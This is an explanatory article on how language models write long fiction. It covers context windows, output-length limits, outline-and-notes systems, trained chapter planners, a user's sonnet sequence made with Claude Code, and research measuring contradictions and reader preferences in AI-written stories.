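A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the request and everything it has written so far. While a story fits in the window, attention heads at each new token can copy information from any earlier token. If the first chapter mentions that a character called Nora can't swim, the model can use this in chapter 30 even if it hasn't used it since. The model can refer back to the story's text just as it refers back to written working in arithmetic.

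English prose takes roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so a 100,000-word novel takes about 130,000 tokens. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) used 30 recent books that ranged from 67,000 to 214,000 tokens and averaged 139,000. Some models have context windows of a million tokens, enough for about seven books of that average length.

But a detail can be in the window and still have no effect. A head divides its attention among positions using the same formula that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose the position that mentions swimming has a match score 5 points higher than every other position's. It gets about 13% of the head's attention in a text of 1,000 tokens but about 0.1% in a text of 130,000 tokens, where it would need a lead of nearly 12 points to get half. Real heads can produce very sharp matches, but a longer story requires sharper ones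 and contains more passages that nearly match.

Something also has to make the model look for the detail. If a child falls into the harbour in chapter 30, the model may be choosing between "Nora dived in" and "Nora threw a rope". An attention head then has to look for facts about Nora and swimming, although the scene hasn't mentioned swimming yet.

Models seem to miss contradictions when they read long stories. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) had a model list the contradictions in complete stories. It listed an average of 3.7 in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000 words, only two and a half times as many in five times as much text. Wan and Chen attribute the lower rate to the model, which can't find and list every contradiction in such a long text, rather than to better writing in the longer stories.

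### Why models used to stop at 2,000 words

In 2024, many models could read more than 100,000 tokens but hardly write more than 2,000 words. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, such as a history of the Roman Empire. Their outputs all levelled off at around 2,000 words, although the software would have let them continue.

The researchers traced this limit to the examples used to turn a text predictor into an assistant, which rarely contained longer responses. To test the explanation, they trained GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, on three versions of the same examples:

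| Longest response in the training examples | Longest response from the trained model |
|---|---|
| 500 words | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | about 1,800 words |

The model had read much longer texts in its earlier training, so a lack of long texts wasn't the problem. It more likely learned to end its responses early. A response ends when the model picks a token that marks the end, and if every example ends within 2,000 words, the model learns to give that token a high probability by then.

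Responses copied from existing models would have had the same length limit, so Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o plan each text and write it one section at a time. This gave them 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Models trained on these examples could write more than 10,000 words in one response.

A year later, *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reached similar lengths without example responses by using reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring responses more probable. Each response got separate scores for length, quality and format. For a request for about 3,000 words, a response of 2,700 to 3,300 words got the full length score of 1, and one of 1,350 words got 0.5. The format score penalised repetition, because a model could otherwise reach the required length by repeating nearly the same paragraph.

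They also trained the model to write a plan before the text. On a set of 100 writing tasks, the version with planning had a rating of 1,221, compared with 668 without it. On the usual scale for such ratings, this gap means winning about 96% of direct comparisons. The plans grew longer during training, then their length levelled off. Wu and colleagues suggest that drafting whole paragraphs in the plan uses up space in the window and adds little. Further training on books, reports and papers before the reinforcement learning raised the rating to 1,447. However, another model judged these comparisons, and on a separate test the final model got its lowest score in literature and art.

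Newer models still have trouble with length. When Wan and Chen asked for a 10,000-word story in a single response, GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of that length on 74% of first attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on only 21%. Systems that write novels therefore usually split the work into many separate requests to the model.

### From an outline to a finished chapter

Wan and Chen's system, NSTAgent, shows how this works. The model first turns the request into a premise of about 300 words. For longer stories, it expands the premise into a synopsis and a few acts. It then writes an outline that gives each chapter a title, a description and a target length. A 100,000-word story has about 40 chapters, but a made-up plot with four is enough to show the method:

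| Chapter | Description in the outline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nora finds her brother Tom's boat adrift, with his coat in it |
| 2 | Silas, the harbour master, lies about where he was that night |
| 3 | A storm traps Nora and Silas in the lighthouse |
| 4 | Nora crosses to the island, finds Tom alive and learns why he hid |

The outline fixes the order of events, Silas's lie and the ending, and it doesn't change after this point. Every call to the model includes it, so the model can prepare for chapter 4 while writing chapter 2. The outline can shape a whole story as the planned word "rabbit" shaped Haiku's line, but the outline is written in text that anyone can read.

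The outline leaves out most details. Suppose that in chapter 1 the model writes that Nora can't swim and that she finds a brass key in Tom's coat. Later chapters have to respect both facts, but neither is in the outline. After each chapter, the model therefore updates a set of notes:

| Part of the notes | Entry after chapter 1 |
|---|---|
| Characters | Nora: at the harbour, wants to find Tom, can't swim, has the brass key |
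| Past events | Nora took the key before anyone else saw it |
| Future requirements | Show what the brass key opens |

The call for chapter 4 contains the original request, the outline, the latest notes, and chapter 4's title, description and target length, but none of the text of chapters 1 to 3. The model's internal activity from those chapters is gone too, because a new call computes its activity from its own input. If the model represented a surprise for chapter 4 while writing chapter 1, the surprise would be lost unless the model had put it into the text or the notes.

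If the model needs Silas's exact words, it can still search the earlier chapters or reread chapter 2. It then writes chapter 4, and the software rejects the draft if its length is more than 20% off the target. Because it has the notes, the model can have the key open a boathouse so that Nora can row to the island, whereas it might otherwise have had her swim. This also answers the question of what the key opens, so the model removes that entry from the list of future requirements.

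The model has a tool for replacing a passage in the new chapter or an earlier one to fix a contradiction, but seldom uses it. In stories of 100,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used it about twice per story and GPT-5.6 Luna about once in ten stories. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having the facts available during the first draft.

Other systems give the model different information for each new part:

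| | Bai and colleagues | Gurung and Lapata | Wan and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Points and length for every section | Sketch of the whole story, synopsis of the next chapter | Outline of every chapter |
| Earlier text | All of it | The previous chapter | None, unless the model looks it up |
| Notes | None | Summary of earlier chapters, descriptions of three main characters | Characters, past events, future requirements |

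Including all the earlier text is the simplest method, but it makes each call longer than the last. Leaving the earlier text out can make the writing less coherent. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write all the sections at the same time, so that none could draw on the others, the coherence score fell by 6%.

Wan and Chen measured what each kind of memory contributes by removing one at a time and counting contradictions per 10,000 words in 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The full system had 8.4. It had 9.4 without the notes, although the model reread and searched earlier chapters far more often, and 9.8 without the tools for rereading, searching and correcting. A simpler system, in which the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter, had 10.9. Each rewrite can drop a detail that seems minor at the time, such as the brass key, and later chapters then have no record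 of it.

Writing 100,000 words this way took an average of 259 calls and cost $1.32.

### Training a model to plan the next chapter

In NSTAgent, the model plans using what it learned in general training, but Gurung and Lapata trained a model specifically to plan the next chapter. It received the information in the table above, reasoned about it in writing and produced a detailed plan. A copy of the same model without this extra training, Qwen 2.5 with seven billion weights, then wrote the chapter from the plan. The reasoning refers to particular facts. In an example from *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a later paper that uses the same task, the model cites a description of a character named Rose as rebellious and sarcastic and uses it to predict what she will do.

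No simple rule can mark a plan for a story as right or wrong, so Gurung and Lapata used published novels. A good plan, they assumed, should make the chapter that the author really wrote easier to predict. They measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual tokens higher probabilities. If it gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The improvement from a plan is:

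improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan) × 100

A plan that lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.6 improves it by 2%, which was enough for the full reward. Plans that improved it by less than 0.05% got no reward. The thresholds are low because even with an excellent plan, a model can't predict most of an author's exact words.

The researchers trained on 22 novels and tested on four others. People who work in creative writing compared pairs of chapters without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the estimated chance that they would prefer the chapter written with the trained planner:

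| Compared with | Plot | Creativity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no planning | 53% | 81% | 77% |
| Same model, planning without the training | 63% | 71% | 65% |
| Model trained directly on the novels' chapters | 90% | 84% | 90% |

The largest gain is over the model trained directly on chapters, which repeated itself badly. With only 20 judgements per comparison, the 65% could easily be due to chance. Oddly, planning improved creativity much more than plot, where the planned chapters did hardly better than the unplanned ones.

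The reward favours plans that resemble what the author did. A plan that takes the story in a different direction would earn little, even if it led to an equally good chapter. Across pairs of chapters, the improvement in perplexity correlated only modestly with people's preferences (0.33, where 1 is perfect).

### A sonnet sequence kept in files

Outlines and notes are just as useful when a person directs the work. One user documented how he wrote a sequence of 15 linked sonnets with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read and edit files on the user's computer. In this form, called a heroic crown, each sonnet begins with the last line of the one before, and the fifteenth consists of the opening lines of the other 14.

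The user picked a theme from a list Claude suggested. He then had Claude turn the theme into a rough story and draft the master sonnet first. That sonnet is an unusually strict outline, since it fixes the first and last lines of all the others. Claude started 14 copies of itself, called agents, which wrote the remaining sonnets independently and at the same time.

In the first draft, most of the rhymes, meter and matching lines were correct. The story was much weaker. The time of day jumped between sonnets, and hints about a missing daughter or a lost wife were never developed. This is unsurprising, since the agents had the linking lines from the master sonnet but couldn't see what the others were inventing.

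The user and Claude went through 11 versions, saving notes and drafts as files, which let Claude return to earlier work without keeping all of it in the context window. The user dealt with the confusing story before single words such as "light", which appeared 14 times in the first draft and seven times in the last. The project cost $43.57, and he estimates that stopping at the first draft would have cost a small fraction of that. Claude could make most of the changes once he pointed out the problem, so much of his contribution was noticing what was wrong.

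### Contradictions in long stories

Finding such problems automatically is hard. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, created plot holes by taking a fact from the first act of a story and having a model rewrite the story as if the fact were false. They joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In Nora's story, the first act might say she can't swim, while the rest assumes she can. People checked that each plot hole was real.

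In one test, models had to say whether a story contained a plot hole. On 200 fairy tales averaging about 2,700 words, almost all the models did little better than guessing. More reasoning before the answer didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

Ahuja and colleagues also had models summarise stories and retell classic ones in a modern setting. Their best detector flagged plot holes over 50% more often in the summaries than in the human originals, and over 100% more often in the retellings. The detector makes mistakes, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that rewriting a story can introduce contradictions, which is a risk for any system that revises its drafts.

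Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, tested longer texts. They gave models 2,000 prompts that called for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and had o4-mini, a model from OpenAI, look for contradictions and quote the conflicting passages. Some of the results were:

| Model | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 |
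| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 6,237 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.67 | 13,393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |

The most common errors were in factual details (such as names, numbers and appearance) and in the order and timing of events. On average, contradictions about dates and times came 30% of the story's length after the original fact, or about 2,700 words later in a 9,000-word story. Contradictions about places came after a similar distance. Slips in narrative perspective, such as a switch from "I" to "she", came after only 5%. The model seems to have trouble keeping times and places consistent over long stretches of text.

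Li and colleagues also found that two Qwen models were less certain of the next token in contradictory passages than in their stories as a whole. They suggest that a system could treat this uncertainty as a warning and check the text there. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because names, numbers and times are harder to predict than most words even when they are right.

Wan and Chen adapted this test for stories of up to 100,000 words. They had a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, report only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, while checking them against everything before. The table compares NSTAgent with the system that rewrites a summary after every chapter, again in contradictions per 10,000 words:

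| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, notes | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The notes make no difference for GPT-5.6 Luna at 10,000 words but make a clear difference at 100,000. A short summary can presumably hold everything that matters in a short story but not in a novel. Even with the notes, a steady rate of 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words would add up to about 70 in a 100,000-word novel, though some of the reported contradictions are probably false alarms.

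These rates are more than ten times those in the study by Li and colleagues, but the count depends heavily on which model does the checking and on its instructions, so the difference doesn't mean that newer models write less consistently. An older writing system called DOME had 1.0 contradictions per 10,000 words in the first study and between 11 and 17 in the second, where it ran on different models. The rates are therefore useful only for comparisons within one study.

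Even then, a lower error rate in longer stories can be misleading. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes another system that checks and repairs a story during writing, reports that some models had lower error rates at 12,000 words than at 3,000. It cautions that this doesn't mean longer stories are easier to write, because dividing a few detected errors by a greater length gives a lower rate.

The lower rates in the first study are partly due to missed errors. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, their checker found 550. Two professional web novelists, who read the stories in full and knew what kinds of errors to look for, found only 171. A reader who isn't looking for contradictions would probably notice even fewer.

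Repetition is a separate failure, because a story can repeat itself without contradicting anything. Bai and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o wrote section by section, it sometimes restated earlier paragraphs and often added summaries. This may happen partly because the model uses the text as memory. Once a phrase is in the context window, attention heads can copy it as easily as they can copy a fact.

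### Consistency and literary quality

A story can be free of contradictions and still be dull. The master sonnet in the user's sonnet sequence met every formal requirement, but he thought it contained nothing new. In automatic scoring of 100,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, too, the notes reduced contradictions by almost 40% compared with the summary, but the quality score, which another model assigned, rose only from 9.0 to 9.2 out of 10.

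Human readers can judge models' stories much more harshly. In early trials, Gurung and Lapata's judges almost always preferred the human author's chapter to a model's, so the researchers left the human chapters out of later comparisons. However, their models were small, with at most seven billion weights.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by expert human writers with excerpts by AI. The readers were 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. When the models were given only a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, and their odds of choosing the AI excerpt for its quality were 0.13 to 1, or about one to eight. The general readers tended to prefer the quality of the AI excerpts, with odds of 1.82 to 1, but had no clear preference on how well the excerpts matched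 the intended style. When the models were trained on copyrighted books, readers preferred their output to the experts' writing.

So whether AI writes well depends on the reader as well as the model. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing blind evaluations of short stories. Readers weigh features of the text differently, roughly in line with their expertise, which helps explain why earlier evaluations disagreed. The analysis covers only short stories in English, and its data can't show that a particular feature causes a reader's preference.

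Both studies are better evidence about prose style than about whole novels. Someone who reads a single excerpt can judge its style but can't tell whether the story stays consistent, for example whether a character who couldn't swim in chapter 1 dives into the harbour in chapter 30.
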